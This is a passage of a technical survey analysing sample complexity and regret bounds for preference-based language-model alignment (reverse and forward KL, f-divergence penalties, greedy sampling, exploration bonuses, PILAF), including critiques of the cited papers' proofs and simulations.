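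In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved that forward KL also has the 1/ε rate. Their algorithm is pessimistic, like KL-PCB, and applies the forward KL penalty in the last step. It needs about ηC*D*²·log N/ε samples, or ηSK(C*)²/ε when each pairing of S prompts and K responses has its own reward. They also proved that the rate returns to the ordinary 1/ε² when the forward KL penalty is weak, as it does with reverse KL.

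The table compares the penalties on problems with separate rewards, for small ε and up to logarithmic factors. C* refers to each penalty's own best policy.

| Penalty | Samples that suffice | Samples every algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| α-strongly convex | ηSK/(αε) | ηS/(αε) |
| Reverse KL | ηSKC*/ε | ηSKC*/ε |
| Forward KL | ηSK(C*)²/ε | ηSK/ε |

The powers of C* in the middle column match the rough calculation above, in which a response contributes in proportion to 1, u or u².

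The difference between reverse and forward KL is larger than the powers alone imply, because C* is larger under forward KL. In the three-response example at η = 3, C* is 67 under forward KL and 17 under reverse KL, and the gap widens as the good response becomes rarer. However, the forward KL lower bound does not contain C*, so a better algorithm or proof might reduce the dependence on C*. The losses calculated earlier for a single rare good response also suggest this, since forward KL lost slightly less than reverse KL despite its much larger C*.

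Forward KL also allows the policy to give responses that π0 never gives, whereas reverse KL makes the penalty for them infinite. So when η is above 1, the best policy under forward KL may rely on responses that no dataset from π0 contains. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 paper therefore assumes that every response has a positive probability under π0, however small.

### Penalties the theorems leave out

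The theorem for strongly convex penalties requires f to have a continuous second derivative that stays above some α > 0 at every ratio. Among power divergences, whose curvature is a power of the ratio u, only chi-squared satisfies this condition, because the curvature of every other member vanishes at very large ratios or near zero. Reverse KL and forward KL have separate proofs, but none of these offline theorems covers Jensen–Shannon or u log u − log u. No argument based on curvature can give total variation a fast rate, because its loss can be proportional to the reward error.

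The limits on the density ratio fill part of this gap. If the true and estimated rewards both lie between 0 and 1, every policy between the learned one and the best one stays within the penalty's limits for that η, and only the curvature inside those limits affects the loss. Under forward KL with η below 1, no ratio exceeds 1/(1 − η), so the curvature is at least (1 − η)². The squared-error identity then gives the coverage-free bound with α = (1 − η)², which is 0.25 at η = 0.5. The learner does not need pessimism. The same reasoning works for Jensen–Shannon when η is below 0.69. Under reverse KL it works at any η, with α = e^(−η), so the bound has a factor of e^η instead of a coverage term. That factor is 20 at η = 3 and about 22,000 at η = 10.

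## Greedy sampling under reverse KL: why no exploration bonus is needed

Under reverse KL with rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under π0. Data from π0 therefore cover all of these policies to some extent. The same limits let an online learner drop KL-UCB's exploration bonus for uncertainty and sample from the regularised policy for its current reward estimate. Researchers call this greedy sampling, but they also use "greedy" for two other procedures that behave very differently.

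### Three procedures called greedy

In the bandit literature, a greedy learner always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. Suppose a prompt has two responses, which users rate as good with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The learner tries each once and from then on gives whichever has the higher average rating. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better response starts with a bad rating and the worse one with a good rating. The better response then has an average of 0 and the worse one's average can never fall to 0, so the learner gives the worse response forever. The learner's expected regret is at least 0.02 per round, or 20,000 over a million rounds. An exploration bonus prevents this by raising the estimates of responses with few ratings.

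Greedy sampling draws from π0·exp(η·r̂), rescaled to sum to 1, where r̂ is the current reward estimate. Suppose π0 gives two responses equal probability and r̂ is higher by 1 for the worse one. Greedy sampling still picks the better one 27% of the time at η = 1 and 0.7% of the time at η = 5, so the learner keeps trying it and new ratings correct the estimate. At η = 10 it picks the better one about once in 22,000 samples, so the correction could take a very long time.

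Best-of-n draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Developers often use it after training to answer users. It makes no response more than n times as likely, but it can cut the probability of low-scoring responses by a much larger factor. The lowest-scoring response is chosen only if all n draws produce it, so at n = 4 its probability would fall from 10% to 0.01%. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the bandit learner that always gives the top-scored response.

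### An algorithm without a bonus

In 2025, Wu and colleagues proved that greedy sampling has logarithmic regret. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from π0.
2. Ask a person which response is better.
3. Refit the reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Use π0·exp(η·r̂), rescaled, as the policy for the next round.

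Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem gives a regret of order e^η·d_E·log(N·T), where d_E is the eluder dimension and N is the number of reward functions in the learner's class. The proof starts from the squared-error identity, as the KL-UCB proof does, and so has to bound the error under a policy between the learned one and the best one. This in-between policy and the learner's policy both stay within a factor of e^η of π0, so even without optimism, the in-between policy can't favour responses the learner rarely gives by more than a fixed factor. The error under it is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the error on the pairs the learner samples. The squared errors then add up to about log T, as they do for KL-UCB.

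The regret does not include the response from π0, as with the helper policy in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. π0's loss is KL(π0‖π*)/η in every round, so including it would make the regret grow in proportion to T.

A learner that drew both responses from π0 in every round would also have a small total loss. Its loss after t comparisons would be at most about η·e^η·(log N)/t, which sums to about η·e^η·log N·log T over T rounds. The theorem therefore shows that the learner can leave out the bonus, but not that sampling from the current policy gives it more information than sampling from π0.

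The offline version fits the reward once and outputs the regularised policy, without the pessimism of KL-PCB. It needs about η·e^(2η)·C·log N/ε comparisons, where C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from π0 and equals 1 if the data come from π0. Instead of the exponential factor, KL-PCB's bound has C*, a coverage term for the best policy, which can be far smaller. At η = 3, e^η is 20, but C* is only 1.9 if π0 gives the good response half the time.

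### The price of leaving out the bonus

Wu and colleagues state their online theorems with a factor of e^η, but their proofs give e^(2η) for the Bradley–Terry model and up to e^(9η) for general preferences.

| Factor | η = 1 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^η | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| e^(2η) | 7.4 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| e^(9η) | 8,100 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10³⁹ |

For the Bradley–Terry model, a small change to the proof recovers the stated e^η. Because only reward differences matter, we can subtract any constant from the reward error on each prompt. Wu and colleagues subtract the average error under π0. Subtracting the average error under the current policy instead leaves pairs with one response from the in-between policy and one from the current policy. Replacing the in-between policy with π0 then introduces a single factor of e^η and gives exactly the pairs that the learner samples.

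Even with the smaller factor, the guarantee is empty when the penalty is weak. With the proof's constants, the regret bound is 4η·e^(η+1) times the eluder dimension and a logarithm. Without those last two factors, it is about 30 at η = 1, 8,000 at η = 5 and 2.4 million at η = 10. Regret in a single round is at most 2, so at η = 10 the bound guarantees nothing about the first million rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual penalty coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1, or η between 10 and 100. The exponent is really η times the range of the reward, and practical reward models do not keep to a 0-to-1 scale.

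Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A simple example suggests that greedy sampling cannot avoid it in the worst case. Suppose π0 gives a good response, with reward 1, with probability e^(−η) and otherwise gives a bad one, with reward 0. The best policy gives the good response about half the time. Until a comparison includes the good response, every possible reward for it fits the data equally well, so a learner that keeps both estimates equal continues to sample from π0. It needs about e^η/2 rounds to see the good response once, and its regret is about 0.69/η in each. At η = 10 this is about 11,000 rounds and a total regret of 760. KL-UCB would find the response after a number of rounds that grows roughly like η², because its bonus for the untried response stays high while the bonus for the common one shrinks. The bonus therefore helps when π0 rarely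 gives the best response.

The paper's simulations do not cover this case. They use six possible responses, describe each prompt and response with five numbers, and set η = 1, with five runs per setting. For the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with two sizes of bonus. For general preferences, where a bonus is hard to compute, they compared it with a form of best-of-n, drawing candidates from the current policy and using the best one as the second response. The regret curves had similar shapes in every comparison, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. Further runs at η = 2 and 3 also converged. The simulated rewards are sums of 25 products of numbers between 0 and 1 and average about 3, so the penalty was effectively weaker than the stated η suggests.

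### Preferences without a reward

In Wu and colleagues' general preference model, where a person prefers a₁ to a₂ with some probability P(a₁, a₂), there is no reward to maximise. The target is instead the solution of a game between two players, who each choose a policy. The first player tries to raise, and the second to lower,

J(π₁, π₂) = E[P(a₁, a₂)] − KL(π₁‖π0)/η + KL(π₂‖π0)/η.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This game has exactly one, in which both players use the same policy:

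π*(a) = π0(a)·exp(η·P(a, π*))/Z,

where P(a, π*) is the probability that a person prefers a to a response drawn from π*. This probability takes the place of the reward. It lies between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium policy also stays within a factor of e^η of π0, and the argument for greedy sampling carries over. Because π* appears on both sides, the formula does not give the policy directly. In their simulations Wu and colleagues substituted a trial policy into the right-hand side repeatedly until it stopped changing.

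Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time, and π0 gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. At η = 3 the equilibrium gives A about 70% of the time, B 6% and C 23%. C's share rises because it usually beats A, the most common answer, and B's share falls because it usually loses to A.

In a game, a policy's loss is how far its score against the strongest opponent falls below the equilibrium score of ½. By this measure, greedy sampling has regret of order log T online and needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons offline. Earlier guarantees for general preferences used optimism or pessimism, and gave regret of order √T and comparisons of order 1/ε². The factor e^(9η) arises because the opponent in the learned game differs from the strongest opponent in the true game, and the proof switches between policies many times to bound the difference.

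### Other penalties, and an exploring opponent

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, removed the exponential factor by assuming a different model of preferences. Each response has a vector φ of d features, and the probability that a person prefers a₁ to a₂ is the sigmoid of φ₁ᵀΘφ₂, or another function of a similar shape. The unknown matrix Θ satisfies Θᵀ = −Θ, so every response ties with itself, and preferences can form cycles.

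The result holds for any penalty that is strongly convex with respect to the total absolute change in the response probabilities. Reverse KL, chi-squared and mixed chi-squared all meet this condition, even though reverse KL's f is not α-strongly convex. The paper also lists general f-divergences, but forward KL and Jensen–Shannon qualify only with a strong-convexity constant that shrinks toward zero as responses become rarer under π0. This is because, once the policy mostly gives two responses that are rare under π0, moving probability between them adds very little to either penalty.

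The proof does not need a formula for the best policy. Let X be the gap between ½ and the learned policy's score against its worst opponent. Against itself, any policy scores exactly ½ whatever the preferences are, so errors in the estimate of Θ matter mainly to the extent that the worst opponent differs from the learned policy. Strong convexity limits that difference. An opponent that gains only X can differ from the learned policy by at most about √(ηX) in total probability. If δ is the size of the estimation error, then up to constants

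X ≤ √(ηX)·δ + δ²,

which forces X to be at most of order (1 + η)δ². This bound involves the error only on the learned policy's own responses, so no in-between policy appears.

The regret bound is η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min for strong penalties and d²·√(T/C_min) for weak ones, up to constants and logarithms. C_min measures how much information the second response gives about the features it covers worst. Because C_min is at most 1/d, the strong-penalty bound grows at least as fast as d⁵, but only linearly in η.

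The learner must already have the exploration policy that supplies the second response. If that policy were π0 in the example with the rare good response, C_min would be e^(−η) and the exponential factor would return. Lee and colleagues therefore do not show that greedy sampling explores well by itself. They argue that developers can get diverse responses by querying several models or sampling at several temperatures, but neither method guarantees a useful C_min over all features.

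### Drawing both responses from the current model

Developers who train online usually draw both responses in each pair from the current model. Kim and colleagues study this practice for DPO with a KL penalty. In each round, the learner samples a batch of pairs from the current policy, gets labels, and runs DPO on that batch alone, always with the original π0 as the reference. The policies are proportional to π0·exp(θ·φ), where θ is a parameter vector and φ is a vector of known features.

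The argument is that coverage can improve during training. Let r be the distance between the current parameters and the best ones. The coverage number C(r) measures how poorly, at worst, samples from a policy at that distance reveal the reward differences that matter under the best policy. It is at most e^(2r), which is about 400 at r = 3, 7 at r = 1 and 1.8 at r = 0.3. If the first batch is large enough to reduce r, the next batch covers the best policy better and reduces r again.

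In the worst case, offline DPO on pairs from π0 needs at least about C(R)/ε² comparisons to bring the parameters from an initial distance R to within ε of the best ones. With R = 3, ε = 0.01 and C(R) = 400, that is 4 million. On-policy DPO needs about R²/ε², or 90,000, as long as each batch exceeds C(R). These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the number of features, and apply when the reward stays bounded as R grows.

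As in the two-stage algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, coverage requires an initial number of samples that does not grow as the target accuracy improves. That number can still be large, since C(R) can be exponential in R and the first batch must contain enough of the responses that matter. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that avoids this requirement. It draws half of its data from a precomputed exploration distribution and converges in two rounds, but finding the distribution means solving an optimisation problem over all responses to every prompt.

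Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on-policy, using a separate reward model to provide the labels. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. In a similar summarisation experiment, with 5 runs of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO stopped improving after its first pass and then declined, while on-policy DPO kept improving. In that experiment the on-policy learner received new labels in each round, whereas the offline learner reused the first round's data, so the gain combines better coverage with more labels.

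### When the reference moves as well

All of these guarantees assume a fixed π0. If each round instead penalises divergence from the previous round's policy, the changes accumulate, and after K rounds the policy is proportional to π0·exp(Kηr). Five rounds at η = 3 are equivalent to one round at η = 15, so the upper limit on the density ratio rises from 20 after one round to 3.3 million after five. Kim and colleagues found that REBEL, which updates its reference this way, peaked at a win rate of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts part of the accumulated change from the reward was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

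The sampling policy can also change the target. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume a Bradley–Terry reward. When comparisons are drawn from a distribution μ, IPO's solution is proportional to π0·exp(η·P(a, μ)), so a response's probability depends on which responses it was compared with.

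Suppose A is preferred to B 73% of the time, and both beat a large set of poor answers about 98–99% of the time. If A and B make up 2% of the sampled responses, P(a, μ) is almost the same for both. At η = 10 and with equal starting probabilities, the policy gives A only 1.2 times as often as B. If A and B make up half of the samples, it gives A 3.4 times as often. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that sampling more from the preferred responses widens the gaps between good answers. A learner that samples from its own policy therefore ends up with less diverse answers than one that samples from π0.

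Chen and colleagues prove that when the learned policy feeds into the next round's samples and reference, training can oscillate if preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto a few responses if preferences follow a consistent order. They also identify settings that guarantee stability. The 90% cycle above shows why an equilibrium can be unstable. If π0 is uniform, so is the equilibrium. When each round applies the IPO formula to samples from the latest policy and the reference stays at π0, small deviations from the equilibrium shrink if η is below about 4.3 and grow if it is above. If the latest policy also becomes the reference, they grow at any η. Wu and colleagues avoid this by solving for the equilibrium in each round instead of responding to the latest policy.

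### Judging only the top-ranked response

These methods seem to work faster in practice than logarithmic regret suggests. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, attributes part of the difference to how regret is measured. Regularised regret includes every error in the policy's probabilities, even when the fitted reward already ranks the best response first. Kang instead defines temperature-zero regret as the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The learner still collects data by greedy sampling. This measure resembles best-of-n with a very large n and ignores the penalty.

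Kang proves that, by this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a fixed constant however long it runs. Offline, with comparisons drawn from π0, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching an expected regret of ε takes about log(1/ε) of them. The reason is that if the best response leads by at least Δ and every reward error is below Δ/2, the fitted reward ranks that response first and the regret is exactly zero, while larger errors become exponentially unlikely as data accumulate. In the online proof, the limits on the density ratio guarantee that the current policy's comparisons remain informative.

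The constants are again exponential in η. For pairwise comparisons and rewards between −1 and 1, the number of rounds in the bound is more than 900·e^(8η) (2.8 million at η = 1) divided by the square of a loss gap that is usually well below 1. The proof shows that this gap is positive but gives no formula for it.

The theorems also assume that, for every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, the best response beats all the others by at least the same Δ. Two rewards in the class that differ by less than Δ/2 on every response must then have the same best responses, because differences that small cannot change which response is best. If a chain of such small steps connects every pair of rewards in the class, they all share the same best responses and the learner has nothing to find out. Linear rewards whose coefficients fill a ball or a box form such a class, as do neural networks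 whose weights fill a box. The theorems are therefore nontrivial only for classes that split into separate pieces, such as a finite list of reward functions.

A uniform gap is also unlikely for language, because a good answer usually has many near-paraphrases with almost the same reward. Kang replies that people cannot reliably notice tiny differences, so the condition should apply only to meaningfully different candidates. Choosing the second-best paraphrase would do a user no harm, but near-ties still violate the condition as the theorem states it. A version that ignored losses below a chosen tolerance would fit this argument better.

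Without a uniform gap, the number of comparisons needed depends on how close the best responses are in reward. Near a tie, a reward gap of Δ moves the preference probability about Δ/4 away from 50%, so detecting it takes on the order of 16/Δ² direct comparisons. That is about 220 for a gap of 0.27 and 160,000 for a gap of 0.01. Since the learner does not know the gap in advance, it cannot use the exponential rate to decide when to stop collecting data.

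Kang's simulations use the same kind of problem as those of Wu and colleagues, with six responses and a reward built from five-dimensional vectors. Kang searched randomly generated problems for one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, and used the 47th. Its smallest gap was 0.27 and its average 1.9. Kang notes that the reward class still violates the assumption because it contains a reward function that is zero for every response. In the online runs, both responses came from the current policy, so π0 supplied no steady exploration. At η = 1, 2 and 3, the regret per round, averaged over 50 runs, fell nearly to zero well before round 100.

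For the offline case, Kang averaged 200 runs and fitted two curves to the regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. On a logarithmic scale, exponential decay had an R² of 0.875 and 1/n decay had 0.656. The comparison favours the exponential curve because it has two free parameters while the 1/n curve has one, and Kang did not report a fit with a free power of n. The fitted regret is already about 0.0001 at 100 comparisons. Since the smallest gap is 0.27, the wrong response scored highest under the fitted reward on fewer than 1 prompt in 2,000. The curves therefore describe only the last few errors, on a problem selected to have no small gaps.

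## Online sampling under a general f-divergence

The guarantee for greedy sampling relies on formulas specific to reverse KL. Wu and colleagues (2026) give two online algorithms that work for a wider range of f-divergence penalties. One adds an exploration bonus to the fitted reward, and the other collects human comparisons of the responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to reward errors. Both learn from Bradley–Terry comparisons and assume that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to a known class of N functions.

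### A bonus for uncertain responses

Round t of the bonus algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy π_t and one from the previous policy π_(t−1).
2. Ask a person which response is better.
3. Refit the reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Add a bonus to the fitted reward of each response.
5. Use the optimal policy for this raised reward, under the chosen f, as π_(t+1).

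As in KL-UCB, the bonus comes from the reward functions that still fit the data. The learner finds how much two such functions can differ on the reward gap between responses a and a', relative to how much they differ on past comparisons. It multiplies this ratio by β, where β² = 4e·log(NT/δ) and δ is the allowed probability of failure, and caps the result at 1. The bonus for a is the average of this capped value over responses a' drawn from π_t.

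With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order η·C·d·log(NT/δ), where d is the eluder dimension and C is the largest value of 1/(u·f''(u)), so C = 1 under reverse KL. With the proof's constants, the factor multiplying d·log(NT/δ) is about 43·η·C. At η = 10 under reverse KL, this factor is about 430, compared with 2.4 million for greedy sampling.

The squared-error identity bounds the loss by η·C times the average squared error under a policy between the learner's and the best one. As with KL-UCB, overestimating the reward lets the bound use the learner's own policy instead. The argument again uses the covariance between the reward error Δ and its square, and differs from the reverse KL case only in weighting responses in proportion to w(a) = π0(a)/f''(u) rather than by their probabilities. If Δ is never negative, this covariance cannot be negative, so the average squared error is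 highest under the learner's own policy.

The same calculation suggests that pessimism should also work offline for any f in this class, with a loss of at most η·C times the average squared error under π*. This would include u log u − log u, with C below 1, a case the offline theorems of Zhao and colleagues do not cover. The result does not appear in any of the papers.

In round t + 1, the learner shows people pairs with one response from π_(t+1) and one from π_t. Comparisons depend only on reward gaps, so the proof subtracts from each error the average error over responses from π_t. The result is between zero and twice the bonus, so the loss in that round is at most 4·η·C times the average squared uncertainty of these pairs. Since people compare the same pairs that appear in the bound, the proof needs no conversion to π0 and has no factor of e^η. The second response is also nearly as good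 as the first, so counting the loss of both would roughly double the regret, whereas drawing the second response from π0 would add a fixed loss in every round.

The proof has a small gap because it calculates C from mixtures of rewards in the learner's class, while the bonus can raise a reward above any in that class. The gap makes no difference for reverse KL, mixed chi-squared or u log u − log u, because 1/(u·f''(u)) never exceeds 1, where u is the density ratio. Under forward KL this expression equals u, so the true factor could be larger than the stated one.

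The bonus has a closed form for linear rewards. With a neural reward model, the learner would have to solve an optimisation problem over pairs of reward functions for every response, so any practical version must approximate the bonus. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2026) shows that existing approximate bonuses under KL and power-divergence penalties steer exploration towards responses that the reference model already favours, which are seldom the ones the learner is most uncertain about.

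### Sampling where the policy is most sensitive

The sensitivity algorithm needs no bonus. When the reward estimate changes slightly, each response's probability changes in proportion to its weight w(a). In each round the learner

- computes the sensitivity policy π', which gives each response with probability w(a)/W, where W is the total weight,
- forms two tilted versions, π⁺ proportional to π'·exp(r̂) and π⁻ proportional to π'·exp(−r̂),
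- draws one response from each tilted policy with probability p, and otherwise draws both from π',
- collects the label and refits the reward, giving each prompt a weight proportional to W·(1 + Z⁺Z⁻).

Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the averages of exp(r̂) and exp(−r̂) under π', and p = Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻). For rewards between 0 and 1, Z⁺Z⁻ lies between 1 and 1.27, so p is between 50% and 56%.

Wu and colleagues introduce the tilted policies as a safeguard for cases where a poor estimate makes a response's weight misleadingly small. They also correct for how much each comparison reveals. The information in a comparison is proportional to the slope of the sigmoid, 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)) at a reward gap of z. Adding up the two ways of drawing a pair gives it a probability of

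π'(a₁)·π'(a₂)·(2 + e^z + e^(−z)) / (2(1 + Z⁺Z⁻)),

where z is the estimated gap. Lopsided pairs therefore appear more often, by exactly enough to offset the lower information in each.

After this cancellation, the information that the comparisons provide about the reward's parameters is proportional to the average over prompts of W·Cov(∇r), where the covariance is under π'. Multiplied by −η, this average is the second derivative of the penalised score given earlier. The learner therefore estimates the parameters most precisely in the directions where errors reduce the score most. The current estimate determines these directions, so the learner doesn't need a confidence bound to identify which other reward functions remain plausible.

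As the number of comparisons T grows, T times the loss is at most about

(η/2) · max over prompts of W(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) · χ²_d,

where d is now the number of reward parameters and χ²_d is the sum of d squared standard normal variables, which averages d. Neither the geometry of the features nor coverage appears in this limit. Under reverse KL, W is 1. With η = 3 and 25 parameters, the average loss after 10,000 comparisons would be at most about 0.009, and the probability of exceeding twice the bound's average is at most 2%. The paper's explanation of this tail bound mistakenly presents the failure probability as the probability of success.

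The published constant also multiplies the bound by M, the largest total weight, even though W already contains this factor. M is at most 1/3 for mixed chi-squared, so the stated constant suggests a ninefold gain over reverse KL, but the proof supports only a threefold gain. As with the earlier comparison of C and M, much of that threefold gain arises because the mixed chi-squared penalty is stronger at equal η.

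This 1/T guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how many comparisons are needed before it holds. The calculation treats the data as if they came from the sampler for the true reward, which the learner approaches only once its estimate is good. In the earlier example where π0 gives the only good response with probability e^(−η), if the initial estimate rates all responses equally, the tilts don't help, and the learner needs as many comparisons as greedy sampling to see the good response once. The theorem also applies only to the policy the learner would deploy, not to π', π⁺ and π⁻, which generate the responses shown to people and can be noticeably worse. The paper's claim of logarithmic regret for both algorithms is therefore proved only for the bonus algorithm.

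### What matching the curvature does not guarantee

Matching the curvature balances the precision between directions but does not minimise the total loss, as the rare-response example shows. The good response has a reward of 1, π0 gives it 1% of the time, and η = 3. Suppose the learner knows that every other response has a reward of 0, so it only has to estimate the good response's reward. The table compares the sensitivity algorithm with drawing both responses from the optimal policy. The figures come from the formulas for large T and assume that both samplers already use the true reward.

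| Penalty, η = 3 | Good response's share under the policy | Its share under π' | T × loss, both from the policy | T × loss, sensitivity algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed chi-squared | 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Reverse KL | 17% | 17% | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Forward KL | 67% | 99.8% | 1.9 | 136 |

Under reverse KL, the sensitivity algorithm reduces the loss by about 15%. Under forward KL it does about 70 times worse, because the good response gets nearly all of the weight. Most pairs then contain that response twice, and comparing a response with itself gives no information. The algorithm could do comparatively better on a problem with many unknown parameters, but this case shows that its guarantee can be weak when a penalty's total weight is large.

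### PILAF, the reverse KL case

The sensitivity algorithm generalises a method for reverse KL. Under that penalty the weights equal the policy's probabilities, so π' is the current policy. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) proposed the reverse-KL sampler in *PILAF* and proved the asymptotic guarantee that Wu and colleagues extend to other penalties.

Feng and colleagues also show that, with this sampler, DPO's updates approximately follow the gradient of the penalised score. DPO's gradient depends on the difference between the true and estimated preference probabilities, while the gradient of the penalised score depends on the difference between the true and estimated rewards. The sampler's extra factor cancels the slope of the sigmoid, which makes the two gradients proportional up to a second-order error. The same algebra works for the other penalties that the sensitivity algorithm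 covers, although Wu and colleagues do not state this.

The practical version of PILAF makes two simplifications. It sets Z⁺ and Z⁻ to 1, so the learner uses the tilted policies half the time. It also applies the tilt one token at a time, by combining the logits (the scores a model assigns to each possible next token) of the current and reference models:

- π⁺ uses (1 + β) times the current model's logits minus β times the reference model's,
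- π⁻ uses (1 − β) times the current model's logits plus β times the reference model's.

Here β is the penalty coefficient 1/η. One response comes from a model moved slightly further from the reference, and the other from a model moved slightly closer to it. Sampling from these tilted models requires running both models, so generating a pair takes on average 1.5 times as much computation as generating an ordinary pair, but no more labelling.

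Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators to label one pair at a time. In the iterative setting, the learner collected a large batch of comparisons before each round of training, and in the online setting it collected new ones at every training step. The table gives the penalised score (reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence) and the KL divergence at the end of training.

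| Source of the two responses | Iterative: score | Iterative: KL | Online: score | Online: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.7 | 35.2 | −7.1 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of 8, by the policy's implied reward | −13.4 | 32.4 | −6.8 | 12.4 |
| One from the current policy, one from π0 | −12.8 | 22.9 | −8.1 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −12.3 | 25.0 | −6.4 | 15.4 |

The paper reports an online score of −8.96 for the third method, but its reward and KL give −8.1. The ranking is the same either way. In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. It also recovered better than ordinary sampling when training started from a policy that had overfitted an earlier dataset. The third method pairs responses the same way as the greedy algorithm that Wu and colleagues analysed in 2025, but it used a modified DPO loss, so its poor online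 score does not directly test their theorem. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final policies, so the experiment measures how efficiently each method fits that reward, not whether people would prefer the answers.

Wu and colleagues suggest that token-by-token sampling also extends to other penalties. This is doubtful, because the reverse KL version relies on log u being a sum over tokens. Under mixed chi-squared, π' is proportional to π/(1 + 2u), and u is a product over the whole response. The learner could instead draw complete responses from π and keep each with probability 1/(1 + 2u). For rewards between 0 and 1, u is at most 1 + η/2 when π is the optimal policy, so at η = 10 the learner would keep at least one response in 13 on average.

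### The simulations

Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on a small linear problem. Each prompt and each of the ten fixed responses is a vector of five random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward combines the prompt and response vectors through a random 5 × 5 matrix. They compared the algorithms against greedy sampling and uniform sampling under two divergences, mixed chi-squared and the one defined by f(u) = u log u − log u, and repeated each run five times.

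They report that both algorithms converged well and that the sensitivity algorithm did best. Greedy sampling was competitive.

The comparison with greedy sampling is weak evidence about the value of the theorem's bonus, because the simulated bonus was much smaller. Its multiplier was 0.1, while the theorem's β would be about 13 for a class of 1,000 functions, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05. The simulated bonus also compared each response with the average response from π0 instead of with responses from the latest policy. The simulated algorithm was therefore already close to greedy sampling.

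The setting also avoids most of the difficulties of language models. With ten responses, the learner can solve numerically for the threshold λ by summing over all of them, which is impossible for a language model. The features are known and the reward is exactly linear in its parameters, so neither the fit nor the bonus needs an approximation. The simulations support the algebra, but they do not show that either algorithm would save labels on a real model.

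### Where the online and offline theories differ

Both online theorems require f' to be invertible and undefined at u = 0, which ensures that the optimal policy gives every response some probability. These conditions exclude total variation and pure chi-squared. The coverage-free offline guarantee of Zhao and colleagues instead requires the curvature of f to stay above some α > 0.

| Penalty | Coverage-free offline theorem | Online theorems |
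|---|---|---|
| Pure chi-squared | Yes | No |
| Mixed chi-squared | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse KL | No | Yes |
| u log u − log u | No | Yes |
| Forward KL | No | Yes, but C can be very large |
| Jensen–Shannon | No | Yes, but C can be very large |
| Total variation | No | No |

Pure chi-squared is the clearest case for learning offline without coverage, but the online theorems exclude it. Even if they included it, the bonus algorithm's factor would not help, because 1/(u·f''(u)) grows without limit as a response's probability falls to zero. Mixed chi-squared is the only penalty in the table that both the offline and online theories cover.

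For mixed chi-squared, the online bound is no better than the bound for a learner that does not explore and draws both responses from π0 in every round. As under reverse KL, this learner still has logarithmic regret, of order (η/α)·log N·log T under an α-strongly convex penalty. For linear rewards with d features, log N and the eluder dimension both grow roughly like d, so this learner's bound grows like d, while the bonus algorithm's grows like d². The non-exploring learner's bound also covers pure chi-squared. As before, it does not count the loss from π0's own responses.

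The online theorem of Lee and colleagues covers the pure chi-squared penalty. They also show that the learner can approximate the exploration policy it needs with an overhead that does not grow with T.

They also analyse a learner that explores for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to one policy. Its regret grows like √T, but it exploits preference matrices of low rank 2r. With the best possible feature coverage, the bound is of order d²·√(ηrT), compared with η·d⁵ for greedy sampling, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10, r = 1 and η = 3, the √T bound is smaller until about three million rounds. The theorem also requires at least on the order of 100,000 rounds, so it improves on the greedy bound only between those two figures.

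### Greedy sampling beyond reverse KL

Greedy sampling did well in simulations by Wu and colleagues, but their paper has no theorem for it. They attribute its performance to the randomness of the regularised policy, which makes the policy explore by itself. The argument below, which does not appear in the papers, uses the limits on the density ratio to test more precisely when this exploration is enough.

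Suppose first that each pair has one response from the current policy and one from π0, as in the 2025 algorithm. By the squared-error identity, the loss depends on reward errors weighted by π0/f''(u). These weights are at most K times π0, where K is the largest 1/f''(u) over the ratios the penalty allows at that η. The errors on the sampled pairs therefore bound the loss, and the regret is at most of order η·K·d·log(NT), where d is again the eluder dimension.

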